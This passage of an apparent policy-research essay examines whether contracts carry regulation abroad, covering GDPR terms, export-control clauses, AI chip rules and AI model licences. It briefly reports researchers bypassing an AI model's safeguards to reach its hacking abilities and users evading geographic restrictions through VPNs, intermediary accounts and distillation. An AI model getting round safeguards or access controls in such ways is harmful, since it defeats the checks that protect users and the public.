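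The effect was small and did not last. By mid-November 2018, the websites outside the GDPR's scope were contacting far more outside services than just before it took effect. Their use of services that set cookies had also returned to its earlier level by October. Such use then fell again in all four groups, at about the time that Apple and Firefox released browsers that blocked tracking cookies. Peukert and colleagues avoid strong causal claims because the GDPR could have influenced websites anywhere, which leaves the study without a clean control group. They did conclude that the Cambridge Analytica scandal at Facebook could not fully explain the initial drop.

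Most of the reduction came from less popular websites, whereas Frankenreiter found that popular ones were more likely to promise Americans equal rights. Small operators may have heard about the GDPR's fines and removed tools they did not need, without thinking much about whether the law applied to them. A large company has lawyers who can deliberately extend its promises, but it also has advertising revenue that gives it a reason to keep its trackers, so its policy would improve more than its practice.

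Nenadic and Rodriguez cite work by Dabrowski and colleagues, who found that European website visitors encountered significantly fewer persistent cookies placed without conditions than American visitors did. Companies that can ask only Europeans for consent can also confine other GDPR protections to them.

After May 2018, suppliers whose privacy policies had said they collected personal data lost about 6% of the websites that used them. Google lost some business but less than its competitors, so its market share increased. More websites worldwide could therefore depend on Google's standard terms, which would make its decision to have one version or two more important than any other supplier's.

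### Templates and a local law in Switzerland

A company can also get European terms from a drafting tool. Nenadic and Rodriguez studied Switzerland, which is outside the EU and whose revised privacy law, closely modelled on the GDPR, took effect in September 2023. They collected privacy policies from Swiss and other European websites shortly before and about a month after that date. They then used a language model, checked against policies coded by people, to assess whether the collected policies complied.

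About 18% of local Swiss websites credited a contract generator, a service that asks questions and assembles a document from prepared clauses. Policies from generators met the legal requirements up to 15 percentage points more often than others. The researchers' checklist included rights, such as the right to erasure, that the GDPR requires companies to mention and Swiss law does not. A Swiss baker who uses a generator may promise more than Swiss law requires because the template already contains the clause. Businesses that use generators may also be more careful to begin with, which would explain part of the difference.

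Compliance rose after the Swiss law took effect, both on local sites and on Swiss sites with European users. The Swiss government had said that firms already following the GDPR would need to change very little, so the increase suggests that vendors and templates had not spread the GDPR thoroughly, even in a country surrounded by EU members. It also suggests that a national law still adds a good deal to what companies do voluntarily.

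### Whether companies keep the promises

A voluntary promise can become enforceable under local law. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a company that breaks its own privacy policy, even though no general federal law requires it to have one. Facebook's automatic face recognition for many Americans contradicted what it had told users worldwide in 2018. According to Frankenreiter, this was among the allegations behind the FTC's $5 billion settlement with Facebook in 2019. A promise Facebook made to everyone because of a European law therefore helped an American regulator penalise it for its treatment of Americans.

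The privacy professionals Frankenreiter interviewed thought companies seldom treat people better than their policies promise. All of them dismissed the idea that a website with special rights for Europeans would quietly grant the same rights to others. A customer outside Europe should therefore not expect a vendor to provide more protection than the exact wording of the contract promises.

It is harder to check whether vendors keep the promises in a DPA than whether they follow a privacy policy, which is public and can be compared with what the website does. A customer that audits a vendor under a DPA normally keeps the findings to itself, and the vendor's contracts with its subcontractors are private. None of the studies of privacy policies or web tracking measured how many customers outside Europe have GDPR terms, how often they use them, or whether subcontractors in places like Cebu sign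 and follow the same terms. Vendors have most of the records that could answer those questions, including audit requests, breach notices and subcontracts. A regulator or a large customer like the Dutch ministry is better placed to ask for them than an outside researcher.

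## Export compliance clauses

Neither the AI Act nor the GDPR punishes a US vendor because a customer in Cebu scored its own staff's emotions. Under US export law, by contrast, a company breaks the law itself if it sells a controlled chip knowing it will end up with a barred buyer. Sellers of chips and software therefore write contracts with what happens after the sale in mind, though it is disputed whether their clauses work any better as a result. Supporters of the contract view can cite export clauses as proof that private terms carry a government's rules around the world. Critics can answer that US export law already covers much of the world, so the clauses only repeat it.

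### A chip seller's terms

Customers who buy Nvidia hardware from xByte Technologies, a Florida reseller, sign its *Export Compliance Certification & End-Use Statement* (2026). Customers of Nvidia's online shop accept a shorter set of promises in NVIDIA's *Terms of Sale* (2025) by placing an order. Together, the two documents contain the usual parts of an export clause.

| Part of the clause | Where the category comes from | What the contract adds |
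|---|---|---|
| No re-export to named countries | Export Administration Regulations (EAR) and US embargoes | NVIDIA: almost nothing, since only unlicensed shipments breach it. xByte: a flat ban on China |
| No barred recipients | The Commerce Department's Entity List and Denied Persons List, and the Treasury's list of sanctioned people and companies | Very little |
| No weapons or military uses | End-use rules in the EAR | xByte: a ban on all military use, licensed or not |
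| Keep records of where products go and show them to the seller | Partly the EAR's own record-keeping rules | The seller's right to see the records |
| Tell the seller about possible violations | The seller | A new duty |
| Seller may cancel an order or stop shipments | The seller | A penalty that needs no court |

xByte's ban covers mainland China, Hong Kong and Macau and has no exception for shipments that the US government has licensed. Such licences are possible. In January, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved some chip exports to China from a presumption of refusal to case-by-case review. (The Bureau, or BIS, is the Commerce Department's export office.) Read literally, xByte's form would put a customer with a valid licence in breach of contract. NVIDIA's list of countries includes Russia, Iran and North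 Korea but not China. NVIDIA also forbids buying for resale, even within the buyer's own country, which US export law does not generally do. It reserves the right to monitor where customers buy from, but accepts no obligation to do so.

### How far US law goes without the contract

The EAR cover "all U.S. origin items wherever located", according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*. They also cover many foreign products with American parts. The usual threshold is 25% controlled US content by value, or 10% for products going to a few embargoed countries such as Iran, and some products have no minimum. The EAR also cover certain goods made abroad with specified US technology, even if the goods have no US content.

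A distributor in Cebu that sells a US-made server to a barred buyer in Moscow breaks US law even if it never signed anything. The *Tri-Seal Compliance Note* (2024), from the US Departments of Commerce, the Treasury and Justice, is about the duties of "foreign-based persons" under US sanctions and export law. It includes examples of enforcement against people and companies outside the US, as the law firm Crowell & Moring notes in *Commerce, Treasury, DOJ publish Tri-Seal sanctions and export control compliance note* (2024).

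The clause itself therefore has only a small effect. Many export duties depend on what a party knows, and US law treats wilful blindness as knowledge. A buyer who has signed xByte's form will struggle to claim that nobody mentioned the restrictions. The form also helps the seller show that it asked, but the clause may do little to stop diversion, since a seller can collect a signed promise and look no further.

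US law requires exporters to issue one such warning. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Destination control statement and other information furnished to consignees* (2024), exporters of most goods on the US control list must state on the invoice that the buyer may not resell or transfer them beyond the authorised country and recipient. The buyer doesn't have to agree to this statement, which gives notice of a duty that exists anyway.

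US export clauses contain statutory categories and cover users abroad, but they are poor evidence that a contract can extend a law's reach, because the law usually already applies to those users. If a distributor in Cebu refuses to sell to a buyer in Moscow, for example, the threat of US prosecution explains its decision at least as well as the contract does.

The EAR mostly do not apply to published software. If a vendor posts its program for anyone to download and requires users to follow "applicable" export law, the clause may therefore require very little. Terms that name forbidden countries, however, restrict users whom the regulations would not.

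### The EU's "no re-export to Russia" clause

EU sanctions bind people and companies in the EU, EU nationals elsewhere, and business done at least partly in the EU, but they do not follow the goods themselves. A Philippine distributor that resells German electronics to Moscow therefore generally breaks no EU law. To restrict such sales, the EU added Article 12g to Regulation 833/2014, its main set of economic sanctions on Russia, in December 2023. The article requires exporters of certain goods to include a contract term that bars foreign buyers from re-exporting them to Russia.

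The duty covers aviation goods, jet fuel, firearms and "common high priority items", which are mostly electronics and components that Russia needs for weapons. According to the European Commission's guidance, *"No re-export to Russia" clause* (2024), it applied to new contracts from March 2024 and to the remaining older ones from January 2025. It does not apply to contracts with foreign public authorities or with buyers in eleven partner countries, including the US, Japan, the UK and Switzerland. The Philippines is not a partner country, so a German exporter must include the clause when it sells listed components to a buyer in Cebu. The Commission says the exporter should not sell if the buyer refuses the clause.

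The Commission also supplies a template, which exporters may use or replace with their own wording. Under the template, the buyer:

- will not sell the goods to Russia or for use there, directly or indirectly
- will use its best efforts to stop resellers from doing so
- will run a monitoring system to detect resellers who try
- will report problems at once and answer the seller's questions about compliance within two weeks

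A breach lets the seller end the contract and claim a penalty, set as a percentage of the contract's value or the price of the goods, whichever is higher.

Article 12g is the clearest case so far of a contract extending a law. The law would not otherwise bind the distributor, the category comes straight from the statute, and the legislature intended the result. The extension is weaker for the next buyer, because the template requires the distributor to use best efforts and to monitor, but not to put the same promise into its own contracts. Article 28 of the GDPR does require this of processors. The Commission's April 2022 advice went further than the template in one respect, suggesting that buyers promise not to resell to anyone who would not make the same commitment.

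Under Article 12g, an exporter breaks the law if it leaves the clause out, or if it learns of a breach and does not tell its national authority, but it is not liable for the breach itself. An exporter that does not investigate its customers will have few breaches to report, although the Commission tells companies to investigate. Companies therefore have a stronger reason to include the clause than to enforce it. Kyocera's *No Russia No Belarus clause*, posted on a German website of the Japanese manufacturer, copies the Commission's template almost word for word and leaves the placeholder "[Importer/Buyer]" unfilled. The only visible change is the addition of Belarus.

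A fall in sensitive goods passing through countries such as Kyrgyzstan or Turkey after March 2024 would not be enough to show that Article 12g reduced diversion. On 22 December 2023, days after the article took effect, the US threatened to sanction foreign banks that handled payments for Russia's military industry, so a distributor might have stopped shipping because its bank refused the money. The Commission also says that many EU exporters were already using clauses that banned re-export to Russia, so the article did not change the contractual protection for some goods.

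Because the article covers only listed goods, a better comparison is possible. If contracts made the difference, shipments of listed goods should have fallen more than shipments of similar unlisted goods to the same countries. That comparison would not fully remove the effect of the banks, which also had reason to be most careful about military components. Records of penalties that exporters claimed from buyers would be more direct evidence, but exporters rarely have a reason to publish them.

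### AI chips in late 2026

The US controls AI chips far more through regulation than through contracts. Exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to China, Macau and other places under a US arms embargo. The law firm alert *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements* (Crowell & Moring, 2026) explains that they also need one to supply any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in those places, wherever the company operates.

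Until November 2026, a Chinese company could still rent the same chips in a foreign data centre. BIS had held since 2009 that providing computing capacity through the cloud was outside the EAR, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, makes four changes:

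- It requires a licence to supply advanced chips if the supplier knows that they will go into a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides significant computing power to companies based in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country, or owned from there.
- It requires a licence to send such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, which BIS considers high-risk for diversion. Companies with US headquarters are exempt if the exporter files reports.
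- It gives chip factories and packaging companies fewer ways to rebut a presumption that the advanced chips they handle are controlled data-centre chips. This applies when the chip's designer is based in a country that needs a licence, or has its ultimate parent there.
- It formally withdraws the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, a worldwide licensing scheme that the US never enforced.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold for "significant" as 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of chips' combined speed. That is roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100s, a standard AI chip since 2022, at about 15,800 units each. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those online shops use. Data centres that already served customers covered by the rule have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence.

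The BIS licensing rule applies to later buyers without any chain of contracts, because it also covers changes of use by people who had no part in the original sale. Suppose a data centre in Cebu buys H100s second-hand from a company in Manila and has no contract with Nvidia or any US reseller. It would still need a US licence to start renting a thousand of them to the subsidiary of a Chinese company.

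Contracts will still matter for enforcement. The rule requires chip exporters and data centres to check who owns their customers, and data centres will probably ask customers to promise that they have no Chinese parent company. The promise would restate a category that the law already applies to both parties.

Resale terms may not be keeping restricted chips out of China. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached the country, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). House Democrats have asked for records on how US officials handled an investigation in Singapore into suspected diversion of Nvidia chips, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026).

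The estimate shows that a great deal got through despite both the regulations and the sellers' terms, but not how much more would have got through without the terms. There are good reasons to expect the terms to have little effect. A buyer who plans to smuggle chips will sign a false end-use statement, because smuggling is already a crime and breaking a contract adds little to the risk. The seller can't disable chips it has already shipped, so its main remedy is to refuse further shipments. That matters to a dealer who wants to keep buying, but not to a shell company set up for one order.

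### Services that the vendor can switch off

In July 2019 the code-hosting service GitHub restricted accounts that it linked to Iran, Syria and Crimea, because of US sanctions. Developers there kept their public projects but lost private ones and paid features. In January 2021 GitHub obtained a US licence and restored full service in Iran. The wording of its terms probably had little effect on either decision, because GitHub was responding first to the risk of US penalties and then to the licence.

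Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has gone further than the law required. Its terms already excluded certain regions, including China. In *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (September 2025), Anthropic extended the exclusion to companies more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in those regions, "regardless of where they operate". Its main reasons were that Chinese law can compel companies to share data or help the intelligence services, and that Chinese companies could use Claude's answers to train competing models (distillation). The Decoder described this as the first such policy by a major US AI company.

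The ownership test closely resembles the one in the chip controls, which also follow a company's parent across borders. But in September 2025 those controls covered chips, and BIS did not treat access to a hosted service as an export. Anthropic therefore applied a type of category from export law where that law did not. The influence may not have come from a single statute. The US Treasury has long applied a 50% ownership test to sanctioned parties, and the Commerce Department published one for companies on its own lists on 30 September 2025, nearly four weeks after Anthropic's announcement. The department then suspended that rule until 9 November 2026 (Federal Register, 2025).

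Chinese companies found ways round Anthropic's restriction. OODA Loop's *Anthropic moves to close loopholes that allow Chinese access to Claude*, which summarises a Financial Times report, says the payments company Ant gave employees corporate Claude accounts through an intranet linked to its Singapore entity. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, reimbursed engineers for personal subscriptions that they used through VPNs, which hide a user's location. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese AI developers of breaking its terms by generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through thousands of fraudulent accounts, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Says DeepSeek, MiniMax Distilled AI Models for Gains* (2026).

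Anthropic has nevertheless worked to enforce the rule. According to a spokesperson in WIRED's *How People in China Keep Outsmarting Anthropic's Geolocation Restrictions*, it uses identity checks and has disrupted networks that resell access in China. It also ran what an employee called an experiment against account abuse and distillation. According to The Decoder's *Claude Code's complicated China problem*, reports described the experiment as hidden code that could flag users in China or linked to a Chinese lab, and Alibaba then banned its staff from using Claude Code. The enforcement may thus have kept out more Chinese users than the rule's wording did, because their employer no longer trusted the product.

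This is some evidence against the idea that vendors police customers only when the state punishes them, because no statute penalised Anthropic for selling to a Chinese-owned company in Singapore. But a competitor was copying its models, which fits Henderson and Lemley's expectation that vendors will enforce the terms that protect their own business.

### When vendors cut off lawful users

A vendor over-complies when it refuses business that the law allows. A clear recent case began on 12 June 2026, when the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models. The order covered foreigners in the US and Anthropic's foreign employees. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the order followed reports that researchers had bypassed the models' safeguards and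 accessed their hacking abilities. Anthropic said it could not block only foreigners at short notice, so it switched the models off for everybody.

American users lost access too, although the order didn't restrict them. This is an extreme case of Bradford's technical non-divisibility. The vendor could not separate the users the order covered from the rest, so the strictest rule, a ban, applied to everyone. On 26 June the government exempted some "trusted partners" for Mythos, and on 30 June it revoked the order (Digital Policy Alert, *United States government adopted export control directive to suspend access*, 2026). Fable returned worldwide the next day.

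The order's legal basis was doubtful. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that a user who sends a prompt and gets an answer never receives the model's weights, code or design, so the EAR would not normally count the exchange as a "release" of technology. The government could reply that someone with enough answers could copy the model's abilities through distillation. The essay answers that people can also reverse-engineer ordinary software, yet the regulations do not treat sharing its compiled form with a foreigner in the US as an export. A customer with employees in Canada sued over the order, but Anthropic had complied immediately, without waiting for a court ruling. A vendor facing penalties has a strong reason to do the same, even if an order later turns out to be unlawful.

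Identity checks like those Anthropic now uses make it easier for vendors to exclude one group of customers and keep the rest, so some over-compliance should fade as vendors get better at telling users apart. This supports Frankenreiter's view that online services can treat countries differently. The same checks will also make it harder for people in the excluded group to get access.

SemiAnalysis counts $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies delayed or cancelled in the first weeks after the November chip rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI. That total is an upper limit on over-compliance, and probably far above the true amount, because it includes the large Chinese rentals that BIS meant to stop and deals that may resume once a licence arrives. Isolating over-compliance would require a count of the lawful customers that vendors turned away, meaning those under the threshold or without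 a Chinese owner. Vendors have those records but little reason to publish them.

By contrast, Anthropic deliberately and openly cut off Chinese-owned companies in Singapore from Claude under the 2025 ownership rule, for reasons beyond legal compliance. The effect on these companies is the same, though, and the contract gives them no regulator to complain to.

### What a penalty on the vendor changes

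The export cases show how vendors police their customers. The GDPR agreements could not, because a processor mostly promises to control its own conduct. When the state threatens a vendor, the vendor checks identities, keeps records and closes accounts, acting within hours if it has to. GitHub and Anthropic both cut off people who had done nothing wrong, so this pressure can lead vendors not only to comply with the law but to restrict customers more than it requires.

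Whether the customer's conduct changes depends on what the vendor still controls. Anthropic could end all use of two models in a day, while chip sellers with stronger legal duties could not stop large numbers of chips from reaching China. For AI terms, whether a model is hosted or downloaded therefore matters more than how the ban is worded.

Neither of the motives that led to enforcement of export clauses applies to the ban on emotion scoring in Cebu. Europe will not fine the vendor if a Philippine employer breaks the ban, and the employer does not threaten the vendor's business. The EU could copy Article 12g and order vendors to impose the ban on foreign customers. Judging by Article 12g, vendors would add the clause promptly, but they would investigate breaches only if the EU also penalised them for failing to do so.

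## AI licence templates and whether their restrictions are passed on

A developer that publishes a model's weights can't cut off users by closing their accounts, and copies soon reach people it has never dealt with. It can only attach a licence that requires anyone who shares the model to pass on its restrictions. Supporters of the view that contracts spread regulation can point to more than 100,000 models with such licences on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models. Critics can reply that little in these licences comes from legislation, and that the restrictions are not passed on once somebody builds a product on the model.

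### How a pass-on clause works

Permissive open-source licences such as MIT and Apache 2.0 let people use, change and redistribute a work for any purpose, as long as they keep the licence text and copyright notices. Behavioural-use licences offer similar freedom but forbid the uses they list. The best-known family is RAIL (Responsible AI License), based on an idea from 2018. The developers of BLOOM (a multilingual language model), StarCoder (a code-writing model) and Stable Diffusion (an image generator) all adopted RAIL licences.

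Under the OpenRAIL version, anyone may use, modify and distribute the model for any purpose not on the list, provided that the next recipient's terms include the same restrictions. *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2024) found a pass-on requirement in all seven behavioural-use licences it examined. This requirement is less demanding than that of "copyleft" licences such as the GPL, which require a developer to release the new work itself on the same terms. A Manila firm that builds on StarCoder can license its own code however it likes, as long as it passes on the model's restrictions.

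Under Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License Agreement* (2024), anyone who uses or distributes any part of the model agrees to the terms. Anyone who distributes it, or offers a product or service containing it, must supply a copy of the agreement and display "Built with Llama". The agreement incorporates a separate use policy. If a user breaks the terms, Meta can end the licence, and the user must then delete the model. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, quote a similar duty in Google's Gemma licence to give "all third party recipients" a copy. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) classes the Llama and Gemma terms as "community licences", separate from RAIL, because they can also restrict naming, branding or the scale of use.

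If a firm in Manila builds staff-monitoring software on Llama 3.2 and sells it to a call centre in Cebu, it must include a copy of Meta's licence agreement. The agreement exempts customers who receive Llama as part of a finished product from only one rule, which requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to get a separate licence. Meta's use policy therefore still covers the call centre on paper, whether or not Meta could sue a buyer it has no direct dealings with.

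### What seven licences forbid

McDuff and colleagues collected 77 clauses from the seven licences. Two researchers independently sorted the clauses by the kind of use they restricted, and the team ended up with 22 distinct restrictions. Three were RAIL licences: AI Pubs RAIL for research releases, BigScience OpenRAIL for BLOOM and CodeML OpenRAIL for StarCoder. The other licences covered Llama 2, the Falcon language model, the robotics platform GRID, and models and data under the Allen Institute for AI's ImpACT licences.

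Most of the 22 restrictions, such as those on harassment, harm to children, disinformation and malware, have no obvious source in a particular statute. One of the most common, found in six of the seven licences, is just a general ban on breaking the law. Five of the 22 resemble European rules.

| Restriction | Licences | Nearest European rule | Main difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use in justice, law enforcement, immigration or asylum, such as predicting crime | BigScience OpenRAIL, among others | AI Act, Annex III and the Article 5 ban on some crime prediction | Forbids uses that the Act mostly allows under conditions |
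| Exploiting vulnerabilities in a way likely to cause physical or psychological harm | CodeML OpenRAIL | AI Act, Article 5 | The Act now requires "significant harm" |
| "Real time" remote biometric identification in public for law enforcement | ImpACT, GRID | AI Act, Article 5 | The Act has exceptions |
| Fully automating decisions that create, change or end a binding obligation | BigScience OpenRAIL, CodeML OpenRAIL, ImpACT | GDPR, Article 22 | The GDPR gives people a right against such decisions, with exceptions |
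| Using personal information to infer more of it without informed consent | Llama 2 | AI Act's ban on biometric sorting, and GDPR consent rules | Covers all personal information, but consent makes it acceptable |

The wording suggests that some drafters worked from the Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act. The phrase "physical or psychological harm" comes from the proposal's ban on exploiting vulnerable groups, and lawmakers later replaced that phrase. The biometric restriction follows the proposal almost word for word. BLOOM's licence banned crime prediction before the EU did. The proposal treated such systems as high-risk, and only the final Act banned them.

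But the drafters did not copy the proposal systematically. The proposal contained four bans, including one on social scoring by public authorities, and none of the 22 restrictions mentions social scoring. None mentions inferring emotions either. The Llama 2 restriction comes closest, since an agent's mood is arguably personal information inferred from other personal information. But the call centre could satisfy that clause by asking its agents for consent, which employees can find hard to refuse, whereas Article 5 has no exception for consent. The licence templates therefore give the agents in Cebu much less protection than the usage policies of OpenAI and Microsoft.

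McDuff and colleagues also interviewed four people who had released AI projects under these licences. The interviewees wanted to share their work but worried about misuse, and they said open-source licences did not suit AI. One of them, a roboticist, wanted terms about physical harm to people and property. They chose restrictions because of concerns about their own models. Those concerns did not come from an EU statute, though one could inform them. McDuff and colleagues recommend licences partly to restrict uses where a developer thinks regulation is too weak or does not exist.

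### Clauses copied from other licences

Licence drafters borrow heavily from one another. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence* compared recent licences by counting the two-word sequences their use restrictions had in common. Most licences shared at least 10% with another licence, and some were almost identical. BigScience, Llama and Gemma, for example, all forbid harassment in similar terms.

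The same study reported on an online licence generator, which adds ten mandatory clauses to every licence and offers fifteen more to choose from. People created 308 licences with it between March 2024 and May 2025. Models were the most common subject, though nearly half the licences also restricted source code. The most popular clauses covered deception, law-breaking and malware.

As with copied DPAs, each copy is weaker evidence that the statute caused the clause. A copied clause can also be out of date. A developer who uses StarCoder's licence for a new model in 2026 repeats the harm test from a draft that EU lawmakers abandoned.

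### When someone modifies the model

To spread, restrictions must be passed on when a model is modified as well as when it is resold. Many developers fine-tune a published model (train it further on their own data) and then publish the result. Laufer and colleagues analysed 1.86 million models on Hugging Face and used the site's metadata to link these derivatives to their parent models. The licence label changed in 14.98% of 320,065 parent-child pairs.

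They then checked whether the changes had a direction. For each pair of common licences, they counted how often derivatives switched in each direction, then looked for the ordering of the top 20 licences that matched the most switches. The best ordering matched 84% of them, compared with about half if the changes were random. Gemma comes first, followed by two Llama licences and two RAIL licences used for image generators. Apache 2.0 and most of the copyleft licences come later. There are exceptions, with MIT in the middle and one OpenRAIL label near the end.

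When a derivative of a Gemma model changes its licence, the new one is most often Apache 2.0 or MIT, neither of which restricts uses. People who download that derivative see a label for a licence that allows any use, although Google's terms required the developer to pass on the Gemma agreement. Although 85% of derivatives kept their parent's label, this is weak evidence that restrictions are passed on, because permissive licences make up more than 60% of all labels on the site and are easy to keep.

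Laufer and colleagues suggest that developers' preference for openness outweighs their fear of legal enforcement. Carelessness is another plausible cause. A parent model's card, the page that documents it, is on average about twice as long as the card of its derivative. About 30% of derivatives' cards contain phrases such as "automatically generated", which suggests that software wrote at least part of them. A developer who publishes a model with default text may not have thought about its licence.

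### When someone builds an application

The largest loss of licence restrictions comes when someone builds an application. In *Don't Trust the Label*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2026) traced 232,270 chains, each running from a dataset on Hugging Face to a model trained on it and then to an application on GitHub that calls the model. They parsed the applications' code to confirm that it used the model, and scanned the repositories for licences. They grouped the licences into categories, including "ML licences", which covers OpenRAIL, Llama and similar terms.

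In 87,639 chains, the dataset, model and application all had a recognised licence. Where the model in these chains had an ML licence, only 4.2% of applications also showed one, while 77.9% of the transitions ended in a permissive licence. Of StarCoder's 321 applications with a recognised licence, 314 had dropped the ML label, leaving its restrictions visible in only seven.

An application may also declare no licence at all, as happened in 24.9% of the chains in which the model had a recognised licence of any kind. If this average also applied to models under behavioural-use licences, about 25 of every 100 applications using them would declare no licence, assuming each application forms one chain.

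| What the application shows | Applications out of 100 |
|---|---|
| No declared licence | 25 |
| A permissive licence | 59 |
| Another kind, such as copyleft | 13 |
| A behavioural-use licence | 3 |

Of the 100 applications, about 75 declare a licence, and about three of those (4.2%) show the use restrictions. These numbers are approximate, partly because a model trained on several datasets puts the same application into several chains. Even if every application declared a licence, only about four would show the restrictions. If the 100 applications were products from software firms in Manila, someone checking their licences would find use restrictions in about three.

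*From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025), an earlier audit by the same group, found that an even smaller share of applications, 0.4%, kept the ML licence of the model they used. Its sample differs from the later audit's because it covered models with more than 20 "likes" whether or not their developers declared the training data. Over a third of the 362,424 links between models and applications conflicted with the model's licence, and in 85% of those conflicts a permissive licence had replaced an ML licence. The researchers' software could suggest a compatible licence for 86.4% of the conflicts, so most developers could have complied without replacing the model.

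### Careless developers or unwanted restrictions

Developers may drop use restrictions because they object to them, or because they ignore upstream licence terms in general. A second 2026 audit, *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026), suggests that neglect explains a lot. It covered only supply chains in which every licence was permissive. These licences still require developers to preserve notices, but only 5.75% of applications kept the notice of a model that had supplied one properly. That is close to the 4.2% for ML licences, although the first figure is for notices and the second is for labels. Developers took more care over their applications' own licences, as about 74% of applications had both a full licence text and a copyright notice, compared with 3.2% of models.

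Copyleft terms are passed on more often. In the July 2026 study, 39.0% of applications built on copyleft models had a copyleft label. Jewitt and colleagues point out that programmers have known copyleft for decades and have tools that check for it, but no comparable tools check for a ban on surveillance. The comparison overstates copyleft's advantage, because some developers choose a copyleft licence for their own reasons and happen to match the model's. It still suggests that people can learn to pass terms on when the terms are familiar and a tool warns them.

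### What a label can and cannot show

These studies measured labels, not what users did, so they don't show whether developers who kept or dropped StarCoder's label used the model for something its licence forbids. A missing label also doesn't prove a breach, because application code often contains only the name of a model and fetches the weights from Hugging Face when it runs. The developer may then never have distributed the model, and the pass-on clause may not apply. The person running the program downloads the model from a page that states its licence, though probably without reading the licence.

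For the Cebu question, the practical loss of the restrictions matters more than the technical breach. A buyer usually sees the application but not the page its model came from, so if the application is labelled MIT, the buyer has no reason to suspect that some uses are forbidden.

The sample also leaves out much of the market. Only 7.1% of models on Hugging Face declare their training data, and the 2026 chains include only models that do. The chains also over-represent popular models and public code, and the Manila firm would probably keep its code private. Companies with lawyers may pass on terms more carefully than hobbyists do, or may remove them more deliberately. Finding out which they do would require the sales contracts of firms that build on open-weight models, because public repository licences are a poor substitute for contracts with paying clients. It would also take interviews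 to learn whether the firms' customers had noticed the restrictions.

### Gates, repackagers and hosts

A developer can avoid relying on pass-on clauses by making people accept the terms before they download the model, a practice known as gating. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) covers each week's most-downloaded models on Hugging Face from June 2020 to August 2025. Gated models accounted for almost none of these downloads before 2023 and about 3.6% in 2025. People who download a gated model have at least clicked to accept the terms, but if one of them publishes a modified copy without a gate, the next user again depends on the label.

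Many people get models through such intermediaries. In the study by Longpre and colleagues, three groups that mainly convert models into more convenient formats accounted for over 22% of recent downloads. Conversion can be as simple as compressing a model to fit on a laptop, so whether a restriction reaches a business may depend on a hobbyist passing it on.

Jewitt and colleagues recommend that Hugging Face and GitHub display the licences of a project's upstream models and datasets and warn when they conflict. *Moderating model marketplaces* (Gorwa and Veale, 2024) describes how Hugging Face promoted licensing as a way to deal with harmful uses it could not see. It also recounts a 2022 case in which a YouTuber trained a language model on posts from an extremist forum on 4chan and let it post there more than 30,000 times. Hugging Face had no policy for this and at first considered leaving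 the model online with more warnings, but then blocked access to it. Hugging Face could judge the model itself, which is much easier than judging how a call centre uses an ordinary one.

### Licences that leave Europe out

A strict law can also lead a vendor to exclude the regulated region and leave its terms elsewhere unchanged. Meta's use policy for Llama 3.2 withholds the usual rights to its multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, from individuals domiciled in the EU and companies with their principal place of business there. Durner, in *Multi-modal Llama EU availability*, quotes the clause and adds that the models' pages on Hugging Face blocked downloads from the EU. The Llama 4 policy repeats the exclusion, according to the copy in ScanCode LicenseDB, a database of licence texts.

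Meta blamed "the unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment" for its refusal to release its multimodal Llama model in the EU, according to Silicon UK's *Meta Refuses EU Release Of Multimodal Llama AI Model*. The main worry seems to have been privacy law. *Meta restricts multimodal models in the European Union due to privacy concerns* explains that European regulators had said Meta might be breaking the law by training models on Facebook and Instagram data. Meta kept its text-only Llama 3.1 available in the EU. It withdrew generative models from Brazil after the data protection authority there struck down part of its privacy policy.

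The clause does not cover end users of a finished product, so Meta gave up some European developers but not everyone who might use its technology. A software company in Paris cannot build on Llama 4's image features, but it can buy a product from a Manila firm that does. Meta decided that, for this kind of model, access to the European market was not worth the cost of complying, and it could easily separate European licensees from the rest. Bradford's conditions for the spread of EU rules were therefore not met.

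European law clearly influenced Meta's Llama 4 licence, but this did not benefit the call centre's agents. The licence excludes European companies, which does not restrict how a Philippine employer uses the model. However, a firm in Manila that modifies Llama 4 and shares the result must pass on Meta's agreement, including that exclusion.

### Fewer restrictions to pass on

A growing share of new models have licences with no use restrictions. RAIL licences, one type that does restrict use, rose from 1% of licensed repositories on Hugging Face in September 2022 to 24% in January 2024, largely because of Stable Diffusion and the models people built on it. Later counts are lower, but they use different samples and definitions.

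| Count | Share with use restrictions | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Licensed repositories, January 2024 | 26% (24% RAIL, 2% Llama 2) | McDuff and colleagues |
| Models with a classified licence, April 2025 | 19% | Jewitt and colleagues |
| Licensed models, 2025 | 12.1% RAIL-type, against 61.5% open source | *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence* |
| Downloads of leading models | 14.5% in 2023, 9.7% in 2024 and 2025 | Longpre and colleagues |
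| 500 most-downloaded models, January 2026 | 21.2% | *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* |

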